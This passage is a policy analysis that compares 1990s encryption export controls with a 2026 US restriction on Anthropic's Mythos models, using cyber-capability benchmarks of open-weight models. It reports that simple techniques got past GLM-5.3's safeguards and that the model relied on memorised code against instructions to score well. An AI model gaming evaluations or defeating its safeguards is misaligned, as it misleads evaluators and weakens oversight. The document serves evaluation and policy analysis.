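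### Companies that grew outside the American rules

Hoffman's team collected examples of foreign sellers using the American rules as a selling point, telling customers that American products came with red tape and weak encryption. Mark Shuttleworth founded Thawte in South Africa in 1995, and the company at first sold a web server with full-strength encryption, which American rivals could not export. Thawte later became a large issuer of website certificates, and VeriSign, the American market leader, agreed in December 1999 to buy it for $575 million.

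Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, depended even more directly on the weakness of export-grade browsers. Its software let a bank's website send the customer's browser a small program that encrypted the session with a 128-bit key inside the browser's own 40-bit connection. German banks bought it because the encryption in their customers' American browsers was too weak. In Finland, Tatu Ylönen wrote SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers securely, after someone stole passwords from the network of Helsinki University of Technology. By the end of 1995, its first year, about 20,000 people in some 50 countries used it, and it became a standard tool for system administrators, including American ones.

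It is hard to say how much of this growth the rules caused. SSH was free and met an urgent need, so it would probably have spread anyway. Thawte made most of its money from certificates, which American companies could also sell abroad. Brokat is the best evidence that the rules contributed, since its main product made sense only while foreigners had weak browsers. It filed for insolvency in 2001, but the internet boom had collapsed by then, so its failure doesn't show how much the end of the rules hurt it.

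### Why strong encryption abroad changed so little

Strong encryption kept a message from the NSA only if both the sender and the recipient used it. If 5 per cent of people used it and wrote to each other no more often than to anyone else, it would protect 0.05 × 0.05 of all messages, or one in 400. Even if 20 per cent of people used it, 96 per cent of messages would stay readable.

Few people outside banks and governments adopted separate encryption programs, partly because the programs were hard to use. In a 1999 experiment, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people PGP 5.0 and 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email. Only four succeeded, and three sent the secret unencrypted by mistake. Most people would encrypt their messages only if the email program or browser they already had did it for them, and American companies made most of those programs. *Privacy on the Line* (1998),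 by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, who opposed the controls, explains that companies did not want to maintain separate versions for Americans and foreigners, so the rules discouraged them from building strong encryption into ordinary products at all.

Crowell relied on much the same idea in 1997 when he testified for the NSA that serious customers would still want American products. The controls stayed in force for more than seven years after volunteers abroad released PGP 2.0, which had a 128-bit cipher. For most of that time, an eavesdropper could read nearly all ordinary email.

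However, the controls caused only part of the delay, because most traffic stayed readable long after they ended. Google did not encrypt all Gmail sessions by default until January 2010, and in 2015 Firefox users still loaded fewer than half of their web pages over encrypted connections. Encryption slowed servers down, certificates cost money, and few customers complained about going without encryption. These obstacles would have slowed its spread in the 1990s even without a licence requirement. The controls probably delayed strong encryption abroad by a few years in browsers and office software, where companies had strong code ready but could not export it. They did much less to protect the NSA's access to the messages it most wanted to read, since a foreign ministry or a careful criminal could put up with an awkward program to get strong encryption.

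### How the 1996 order set foreign availability aside

The Export Administration Act of 1979 normally required the Commerce Department to consider whether a product was available from other countries. Companies could use this requirement to argue that a control was pointless, and encryption exporters expected to be able to make the same argument when Commerce took over export controls on their products in 1996.

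President Clinton's 1996 order transferring control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department exempted them from the Export Administration Act's foreign-availability provisions. Clinton declared that these exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that officials could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. The secretary of commerce could still choose to consider foreign products when deciding on a licence.

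Clinton's first reason was consistent with the delay argument, because a foreign program that few people use does not make a control useless. The second also had some basis, since a public ruling on which foreign ciphers were comparable would have hinted at which ones the NSA could read. But together, they left exporters with no way to test whether the controls still achieved anything. Officials did not have to act on the surveys, even if the findings embarrassed them.

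Current law treats foreign availability differently for the power that Commerce used in June 2026. When officials identify an emerging technology to control, the Export Control Reform Act requires them to consider its development abroad and whether a control would limit its spread. Commerce considered neither in its letter to Anthropic.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

People were slow to adopt encryption, which kept email readable, but slow adoption gives no comparable protection against hacking tools. An attacker can use a downloaded open-weight model without anyone else adopting it, and the victim doesn't have to install anything, so one copy is enough for a competent criminal group to carry out attacks. The date a comparable model first becomes available therefore matters far more than it did for encryption.

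In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared Moonshot's new model with the best American ones. They used two tests:

- ExploitBench has 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model gets the flaw and has to turn it into an attack, and it earns credit for each stage. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The last stage is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
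- On the 32-step company network that Mythos Preview had been first to finish, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off, so ordinary users would have got less capability from them. Kimi K3's overall score also has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone. On this evidence Commerce could have argued in July that no freely available model was comparable to Mythos. Anthropic could have replied that Kimi K3 had still completed the network attack once, so small, badly defended companies were already at risk from a model that anyone could soon download.

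### Measurements of the lag since then

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, also estimates the gap in time by matching each open model with the earlier closed model whose results were most similar. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched it with Opus 4.6. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

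AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The testers probably underestimated the open models slightly because they did not tune them for the tasks. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, but an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

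Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. It also concludes that models comparable to Mythos Preview have now arrived. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but this conclusion reflects poorly on Anthropic's own lead.

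In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Its index combines several hacking benchmarks into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the open model GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview has 165, and the best closed models had reached 171. Epoch counted back from October, when it published the comparison, but GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, four to six months after the two OpenAI models. Someone designing a restriction should use the time between releases, because it measures how long the closed models had no freely available equal, while the gap counted back from the present grows every day until the next open model appears.

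A higher score can also come partly from memory. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used its memory of the original code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. It repeatedly did so even when told not to reproduce code from memory. Closed models also use this shortcut, so it may not distort the comparison much, but it makes every absolute score less reliable. Irregular also ran 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, which are harder to complete from memory. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open-weight model.

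AISI published its most recent comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), in December. Moonshot's newest model did about as well as Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department restricted in June, on three new simulated networks with better defences than the old one. Moonshot had announced its model on 24 October and released the weights in November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive abilities, so either the reduction was small or the model would otherwise have done better still.

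Neither model finished the institute's hardest network, which has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Two newer OpenAI models had already finished it, breaking in on every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The open models are approaching the level the closed models reached in June, but the closed models are still improving.

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. AISI measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete reliably, and in February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead of another can complete tasks 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)), and a model seven months ahead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that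 newer models have since outpaced the estimate, so the same lag now means a larger difference in ability.

### What holds rivals back

Anyone with a textbook and patience could write an encryption program, but building a frontier AI model takes many chips, a lot of money and people who know how to use both. Chips are the most unevenly distributed of these. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

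If computing power were all that mattered, China would be much further behind. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that costs at the frontier grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. If a developer has 7.2 times less computing power than the leader and its supply grows at that rate, it would need 1.6 to 2.8 years to reach the leader's present level. The measured lag is four to seven months, so Chinese developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways.

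Like distillation, post-training can help foreign developers catch up. In this stage, a developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on particular skills. Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training. The underlying model stayed the same, but its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. Zhipu announced the two models only two months apart. It also wrote that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected, which resembles Anthropic's experience with Mythos.

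Chips still limit what a rival can do with a good model. A company short of chips can serve fewer customers, run fewer experiments and give each task less computing time, and training the next underlying model keeps getting more expensive. But a chip shortage does little to protect the United States against a single attacker, because running a finished model costs far less than training it.

China is less constrained by money and talent than America's allies are. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that about 47 per cent of the top fifth of AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, while 28 per cent worked there and 42 per cent worked in the United States. A rule barring foreign employees from the best American models could lead some Chinese researchers in the United States to return home with knowledge that no export control covers.

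Withholding a model from the public has not visibly slowed rivals either. Open models matched Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic sold to anyone, after four to seven months. An open model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted users, on AISI's networks after five to six months. So far the lag seems to depend mainly on how fast rivals work, but there are too few cases to be sure, and rivals could still learn from the public Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's general skills.

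### China's own controls

Because only a few companies can build such models, their governments have some influence over how long a foreign restriction lasts. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of access that the June letter to Anthropic cut off.

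The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to the ChinaTalk newsletter's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

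If officials in Beijing apply the simplified procedure generously, the flow of open weights will hardly change. If they start refusing licences for the strongest models, it could take longer for a downloadable equivalent of an American model to appear. Criminals would then have to wait longer, and so would defenders in Europe or Africa who were counting on Chinese weights as a backup. The delay would not affect China's own intelligence services, which were the users Commerce named when it justified the June order.

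A restriction lasts against criminals until the weights of a comparable model are public, but against the Chinese state it lasts only until a Chinese laboratory has such a model running internally, which happens earlier. Zhipu had GLM-5.3 at least two weeks before it planned to publish the weights, and outsiders can't see how much longer the company had been using it. The published lags therefore overstate how long a restriction lasts against the Chinese state, the adversary that officials worry about most.

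### A worked estimate

The table pairs each open-weight model with the closed model it roughly matched. The last column gives the time from the closed model's release to the publication of the open model's weights.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, spring 2026 | 5 months |
| AISI's 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
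| 32-step network, average progress | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step network, first complete attack | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, weights promised for 27 July 2026 | 3.6 months |
| Epoch's hacking index | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, March and April 2026 | GLM-5.3, late August 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| AISI's three new networks | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 5 to 6 months |

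The shortest figure is the least comparable, because Kimi K3 finished the network once in ten attempts and Mythos Preview finished it three times. Without that figure, the range is four to seven months.

Defenders cannot use all of that time, because they must first find a flaw, the developer must write a fix, and users must install it. If these steps take S, F and P days and the lag is L, the time left over is L − (S + F + P). Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives developers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, which is a reasonable ceiling for F. For P, Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations needed about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. The browser figures in the second row are assumptions for a fast developer whose product updates itself.

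| Case | S | F | P | Days left if the lag is 120 days | Days left if the lag is 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business software, flaw found on the first day | 0 | 90 | 55 | −25 | 65 |
| Browser with automatic updates | 0 | 14 | 14 | 92 | 182 |
| Business software, defender admitted three months late | 90 | 90 | 55 | −115 | −25 |

For ordinary business software, the head start is therefore about as long as the repair work. At the midpoint of 165 days, defenders must find a flaw within the first 20 days if half of its users are to be safe when a comparable open model arrives. Browser makers are in a much better position. The third row resembles the position of the EU's cybersecurity agency, which received Mythos 5 three months after the first partners. For such a defender, the head start ends before the repairs are done. Each day an ally waits for access leaves it one less day to prepare,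 so a slow licensing process can cancel most of the benefit the restriction was meant to give it.

The sum also assumes that nobody attacks a flaw before users have installed the fix. Mythos Preview had already turned published fixes into attacks in April, and open models can now do so too. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The attacker could read files and steal saved passwords if the victim just visited a web page. Developers can reduce the danger by sending out the update when they publish the code. A restriction that gives them a few months should push them to make that change as well as repair individual flaws.

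Some early evidence shows what happened as the window closed. In the second half of October, about eight weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, developers disclosed so many critical flaws that commentators began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes reports that incident responders were under strain, but sees this as a sign that the system was working because more people were drawn into repairing old software. Both readings fit the facts, since more searching by either defenders or attackers would produce more disclosures.

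Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If freely downloadable models continue to lag by 120 to 210 days, one will match it between March and June 2027. Defenders who want flaws in business software fixed by March would have needed to find them before Mythos 5.2 existed.

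## Counting the costs to sellers, defenders and the restricting state

Gaining a head start of a few months harms several groups. Sellers lose customers, and they and their remaining customers spend time and money on compliance. People who cannot get the tool may be less secure. The government that imposes the restriction may lose influence over a market that its companies used to lead. In the 1990s most published figures were for lost sales, so people argued mainly about those. The National Research Council committee thought the value of the business information at risk would exceed every other figure, if anyone could measure it.

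### Forecasts of lost American sales

The Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobby for 13 large technology companies including IBM and AT&T, produced the best-known forecast in December 1995. It estimated that export controls would put at risk $3 billion to $6 billion of encryption sales in 2000, and $30 billion to $60 billion of sales of the computer systems that went with them. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996) reproduces a newspaper brief that explains the upper estimate for computer systems. The companies expected American sales of computer systems to reach $200 billion in 2000 and thought they could lose 30 per cent of that.

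At both ends of the range, the computer sales at risk are ten times the encryption sales at risk. The forecast therefore depended on foreign customers rejecting a whole American computer system because its encryption was weak. A bank ordering a complete payment network might do that. An ordinary office could keep its American computers and buy a German encryption program, so American companies would lose only one dollar of every eleven the forecast counted. The forecast loss of 30 per cent also looks high because American customers could legally buy strong encryption at home. If half of the $200 billion came from abroad, the industry would have had to lose 60 per cent of its foreign business.

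The figure's meaning changed as people repeated it. The study estimated "potential" exposure, meaning sales that the controls might affect. In the newspaper's headline, this became a cost. Then Keyworth and Colton (1996), in *The Computer Revolution, Encryption and True Threats to National Security*, an essay against the controls, warned of a possible 30 per cent loss of market share.

In April 1998, the Economic Strategy Institute (ESI), a Washington think tank, published a broader estimate that forecast a loss of at least $35 billion over five years (Gillogly, 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). Its main author, Erik Olbeter, called it the first systematic calculation by an organisation outside the high-tech industry. ESI added indirect losses, such as the savings that companies missed when they avoided cheaper networks for fear of eavesdroppers. *Economic Risks*,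 a student project at Stanford, lists the other components as lower confidence in online commerce, the resulting drop in sales of networking equipment, and "spillover" effects.

*Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) reports that the institute's highest estimate of the cost of encryption regulations was $96 billion, or $140 billion if the government also required key escrow. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that key escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year. The institute's extra $44 billion, spread over five years, is $8.8 billion a year, more than four times the budget office's highest figure.

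Two estimates for 1993 differed even more. The Software Publishers Association cited a National Computer Security Association survey that found $160 million of known losses. The Business Software Alliance, another trade body, estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk, roughly 40 to 55 times as much.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Amount | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
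| National Computer Security Association survey | 1993 | $160 million | Losses that companies knew about |
| Business Software Alliance | 1993 | $6 billion to $9 billion | Revenue at risk |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | 2000 | $33 billion to $66 billion | Encryption and computer sales at risk |
| Economic Strategy Institute | 1998 to 2002 | $35 billion to $96 billion | Lost sales and indirect losses |
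| Economic Strategy Institute | 1999 | $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion | Cost to consumers |

The last row comes from *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*, a paper by FreedomWorks, a campaign group that opposed the controls. If the 1999 figure counts the same things as the five-year total, and the loss in 1998 was no larger, then at least $29 billion of the $35 billion must fall in 2000 to 2002, or at least $76 billion of the $96 billion in the higher estimate. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000, so about four-fifths of ESI's predicted damage fell in years when the controls were largely gone, and nobody can check it directly. The computer industry's forecast for 2000 has the same problem.

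Events before 2000 partly test the forecasts of sellers' losses, and they don't support the larger ones. At the end of the decade, Microsoft and Netscape still made nearly all the world's browsers, and Compaq, a Texan company, sold the most personal computers. Some sellers did lose a great deal. The Software Publishers Association told the National Research Council committee about a company that had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES products to a foreign firm. The European division of another company thought it had lost half its business with banks, defence firms, telephone companies and governments. Losses of a few hundred million dollars a year therefore seem likely, but losses of tens of billions were only forecast.

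Even an accurate count of lost sales would overstate the cost to the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* defines the national cost as the lost gain from trade, which is usually a fraction of the sale. If a company loses a $100 order that would have cost it $85 to supply, the country loses about $15, as long as the workers and capital are employed elsewhere. The service put this loss at $500 million to $14 billion in recent years for American export controls on all goods. Slower long-run growth might add to that, but is much harder to estimate.

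### The National Research Council's judgement

The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its lowest plausible figure was a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only products sold purely for security, and its highest was many tens of billions, counting everything that might contain encryption. It also found that nobody could define a lost sale. Suppose a foreign ministry invites only European companies to bid for a secure network. It may have wanted to avoid American licensing or thought American prices too high, and it has no reason to tell the excluded companies which it was.

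Complying with the controls took sellers time, and none of the forecasts estimated the value of that time separately. The NSA reported that licensing took a few weeks, but it counted from when it received a formal application. Companies counted from their first conversation with the agency, and much of the delay came before they applied, while they negotiated changes to the product. One company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Officials told it that approval would be a formality, but it was still waiting more than a year later. Small companies had no export lawyers, and the committee thought they were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products altogether.

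The controls also weakened security inside the United States, since many companies sold Americans the same weak version they could export. The FBI told the committee that the controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption at home. That slowdown helped the bureau read suspects' messages, but it also left American companies easier to spy on.

The committee worried about lost influence even though it could not measure it. American companies that applied for licences often showed officials their source code, so the government learned how the products worked. A foreign company had no reason to do that, and its own government might press it to sell Americans weak products. Lost markets were also hard to win back. Sales data for Lotus Notes showed that once about 200 people in a company used the program, it usually spread to everyone else, and a rival then had little chance. A control in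 the early years of a market could therefore do lasting damage even if officials soon lifted it.

The National Research Council committee concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that the government relax the export controls gradually but not eliminate them, because they still helped the NSA collect foreign messages, though it expected that help to decline. The 13 of its 16 members who held security clearances thought the public could debate the policy without the secret details. The committee's conclusion deserves more weight than the industry's forecasts, but the committee reached it by judgement and never put a dollar value on the intelligence.

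The NSA estimated that its intercepts had brought American industry tens of billions of dollars over several years. That is about as large as the industry's forecasts of lost sales, and outsiders could verify neither figure. The NSA's estimate also includes intercepts that it would have read without any controls. If the intercepts were worth $20 billion and one in ten would have been unreadable without the controls, the controls would have contributed $2 billion.

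### What the June withdrawal cost

The evidence on the 2026 order is best for the first few hours. Simon Willison, a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The 36th message got a reply at 9:58 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, and the 37th failed a minute later with an error recommending Opus 4.8 (Willison 2026). That was four hours and 38 minutes after the letter reached Anthropic. A program halfway through a long job would presumably have got the same error. There is no public count of how many jobs stopped or how much work people lost.

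Customers, including American companies, then had to trace where they were using the models, as Greenberg Traurig advised. If 10,000 businesses each spent 20 hours on this at $100 an hour, it would cost $20 million, but nobody has published the real number of businesses or hours.

Some government defenders, including the NSA, lost their tools. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours (Defense One, 2026). Warner was recounting a private conversation and gave no count of flaws found or fixed, but if his account is roughly right, the agency lost the newest version when it most needed it. The order also interrupted work that might have reassured officials. Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* reports that Britain's AI Security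 Institute lost access to models it was evaluating.

Anthropic's loss is unknown. Fable had been on sale for three days, so there was no normal level of sales to compare with, and customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which still earned the company money. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's share prospectus, says that Anthropic listed the June shutdown among the government actions that could hurt its business and warned that similar ones could follow. The report gives no dollar figure for June. Companies selling shares list almost anything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic takes the risk seriously but not how large the risk is. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes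 that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that the share sale faced the threat of another shutdown.

No public purchasing data show that customers have moved to other American or Chinese suppliers because of the order. The closest evidence is a Pentagon statement, reported by Fortune (2026), that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. But the Pentagon had been cutting ties with the company since February over a different dispute, so Anthropic was already losing those sales. Anthropic has also released better models since June, which would hide some departures. A fairer test would compare how spending by foreign and American customers changed after June. If American spending on Anthropic rose by 50 per cent and foreign spending by only 40, the gap would roughly indicate how much the order had hurt trust abroad.

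James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, says that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers and that the damage will be difficult to undo. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says that countries may turn to Chinese AI. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that competitors in less regulated countries could grow faster. All three are predictions. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that allied leaders complained at once, but the EU's cybersecurity agency still took Mythos 5 when it became available to the agency in September.

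Claims about harm to defenders are mostly predictions too. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that two days after the order, 54 security professionals signed an open letter calling it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders. But the letter also said that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Kimi 2.7 could already find insecure code just as well. If so, defenders could have used those models for the 18 days and lost little. The loss was real if Mythos was much better, but then the government also had a real reason to worry about who had it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction can slow patching, which is plausible, but no one has shown that it did.

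Anthropic and its partners found roughly ten thousand serious flaws by late May, or about 200 a day. At that rate, an 18-day gap would have delayed about 3,600 findings. The true number is probably smaller, because some partners kept the older Mythos Preview and the approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back after 14 days. Flaws were also already being found faster than they were repaired, so many of the delayed findings would have had to wait for repair anyway.

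### What restricted access gained

Those ten thousand flaws are the best evidence that limited access helps defenders, but no comparable total for repairs is public. Even that total would not show how many attacks the program prevented, because attackers would never have found most of the flaws. If nine in ten were genuine and users fixed half of those in time, the program would have led to 4,500 useful repairs. It would have prevented four or five attacks if attackers would otherwise have exploited one in 1,000 of the repaired flaws, and 225 if they would have exploited one in 20.

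Defenders found the flaws because they had access to Mythos. The restriction helped only by keeping the model from attackers in the meantime, and it kept some defenders out as well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April these included the main American civilian cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA had already lost more than a third of its staff, and operators of power grids and water systems often rely on it to tell them which threats to deal with first. Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the NSA had reported that most organisations with Mythos were using it to scan their own networks. Those scans help the organisations themselves, but they do less for anyone without access than repairs to widely used software would.

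The measured evidence on attackers is encouraging but thin. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, but that finding covers only the misuse the company detects. The June order probably delayed attackers very little, since other models could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report, and nobody outside the government knows of an attack that the shutdown stopped.

The Stimson Center argues that officials and companies that spend time and money keeping a model away from attackers have less left for repairing old software, a drawback rarely included in such accounts. The administration had also proposed cutting CISA's budget by about $700 million. Still, the center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

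### A ledger for an allied-governments-only rule

Before adopting a restriction, officials could list each cost and benefit, say who bears or receives it, and mark whether the figure is a measurement, an assumption or a guess. They also need a baseline, so that they don't credit a new export rule with what a company's own vetting already achieves.

The table applies this to a rule that would let allied governments use a model like Mythos but exclude foreign companies. The baseline is Project Glasswing in early June, when it had about 200 organisations in more than fifteen countries. At most about 150 were foreign companies, because nearly all of the first 50 or so were American. The table covers six months, which is near the upper end of the time before a comparable open-weight model appears. Fable would stay on sale everywhere.

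| Entry | Who bears it or gains | Estimate for six months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | The American developer | $1.5 million to $75 million | Assumed spending |
| Compliance | The developer and its approved customers | $0.2 million to $2 million | Assumed hours |
| Security lost by excluded companies | Those companies and their customers, some of them American | Up to 30,000 flaws found late in the first seven weeks; damage unknown | Extrapolated from findings in April and May |
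| Influence lost | The United States | Unknown | Predictions only |
| Lower risk of a leak | Anyone an attacker might target | 6 to 30 percentage points | Assumed leak rates |
| Intelligence kept | American and allied spy agencies | Unknown | Secret, if an estimate exists |

The sales figure assumes that each excluded company would have spent between $20,000 and $1 million a year. The lower amount is about what Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost. The compliance figure assumes 10 to 100 hours of checking for each of the 200 organisations, at $100 an hour. Ten thousand flaws found among 50 partners is 200 each, so at that rate 150 excluded companies would miss 30,000. This is an upper limit, because Anthropic made some of the original findings itself, the first partners had unusually large amounts of code, and excluded companies could use other models.

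The leak estimate assumes the rule would leave about 80 organisations with access, the 50 early members plus 30 allied agencies. At a yearly leak rate of 1 in 1,000 per organisation, the chance of at least one leak in six months falls from 9.5 per cent with 200 organisations to 3.9 per cent with 80. The Discord group's access in April suggests the real rate may be higher. At 1 in 100, the chance falls from 63 to 33 per cent.

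Counting intelligence gains is awkward for an alliance because if a company in an allied country fails to find a flaw, the NSA might use it against that company. Officials could count the same unrepaired flaw as a gain for American intelligence and a loss for the ally's security. Chinese and Russian spies could also exploit it.

Leaving out security losses, influence and intelligence, the rule costs between $1.7 million and $77 million. It would pay for itself if a leak did at least $6 million of damage on the most favourable assumptions, or about $1.4 billion on the least favourable. If attackers used one in 1,000 of the 30,000 late findings and each attack cost $5 million, security losses would add $150 million to the cost of the rule. That would raise the second figure to about $4 billion.

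Leaks have caused that much damage, though rarely. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack, which used a stolen NSA exploit, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The Discord group did no known harm, and a provider can close a stolen account, so a typical leak would probably cost much less than NotPetya.

Officials can judge each organisation separately instead of admitting all 150 companies or none. Each extra organisation raises the chance of a leak within six months by 0.05 to 0.5 percentage points. Even if every leak cost $10 billion, admitting one more would have an expected cost of $5 million to $50 million. Admitting Swift would probably be worth that risk, because so many banks rely on it. Admitting an ordinary manufacturer that only wants to scan its own network would not be, unless a typical leak did far less damage than NotPetya.

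## Answering industry pressure and deciding when to relax

Companies that lose sales to an export restriction will press the government to lift it, whether or not it still does any good. American software companies did so for most of the 1990s, and officials offered them a series of compromises before giving up most of the encryption controls in January 2000. Anthropic got the controls on its models lifted in 18 days, mostly through private meetings. In both cases, officials had not decided beforehand what would end the restriction.

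### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones and similar equipment, to settle the dispute over strong encryption. The chip used an 80-bit cipher, so an eavesdropper would have to search about a trillion times as many keys as with export-grade encryption. In return, two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key to every chip. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* treats Clipper and the export limits as the two main encryption disputes of the early 1990s. Officials linked them by promising that companies could easily export products containing the chip.

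Each chip had a serial number and a permanent key. When two people made an encrypted call, their telephones agreed on a new key for that conversation. Each chip encrypted the conversation key with its permanent key, then attached its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that helped the receiving chip spot a fake. It scrambled this package with a key common to all the chips and sent it at the start of the call. Police tapping the line could unscramble the package, read the serial number and take a court order to the two agencies that each held half of the chip's permanent key. Both halves were needed to rebuild that key, which unlocked the conversation key.

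In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, discovered that a user could feed random packages to a chip until it accepted one. This took about 42 minutes on average, because the chip checked packages with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. The conversation would then have full 80-bit protection, and the police would learn nothing from the package. A 42-minute wait was too long for a phone call, but the trick would have worked for email.

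Clipper failed mainly because hardly anyone wanted it. The scheme was voluntary, so criminals could buy something else, and foreign customers had no reason to choose a telephone when American agencies held copies of its keys. Only two of about 320 public comments on the proposed standard supported it. The government still adopted the standard for its own use in February 1994.

Representative Maria Cantwell, whose district was home to Microsoft, introduced a bill to free most mass-market encryption from export controls. She dropped the proposal after Vice President Al Gore wrote to her in July 1994 that the administration would study the market and consider schemes in which private companies would hold copies of users' encryption keys. The study came out in January 1996, so the letter gained officials about 18 months.

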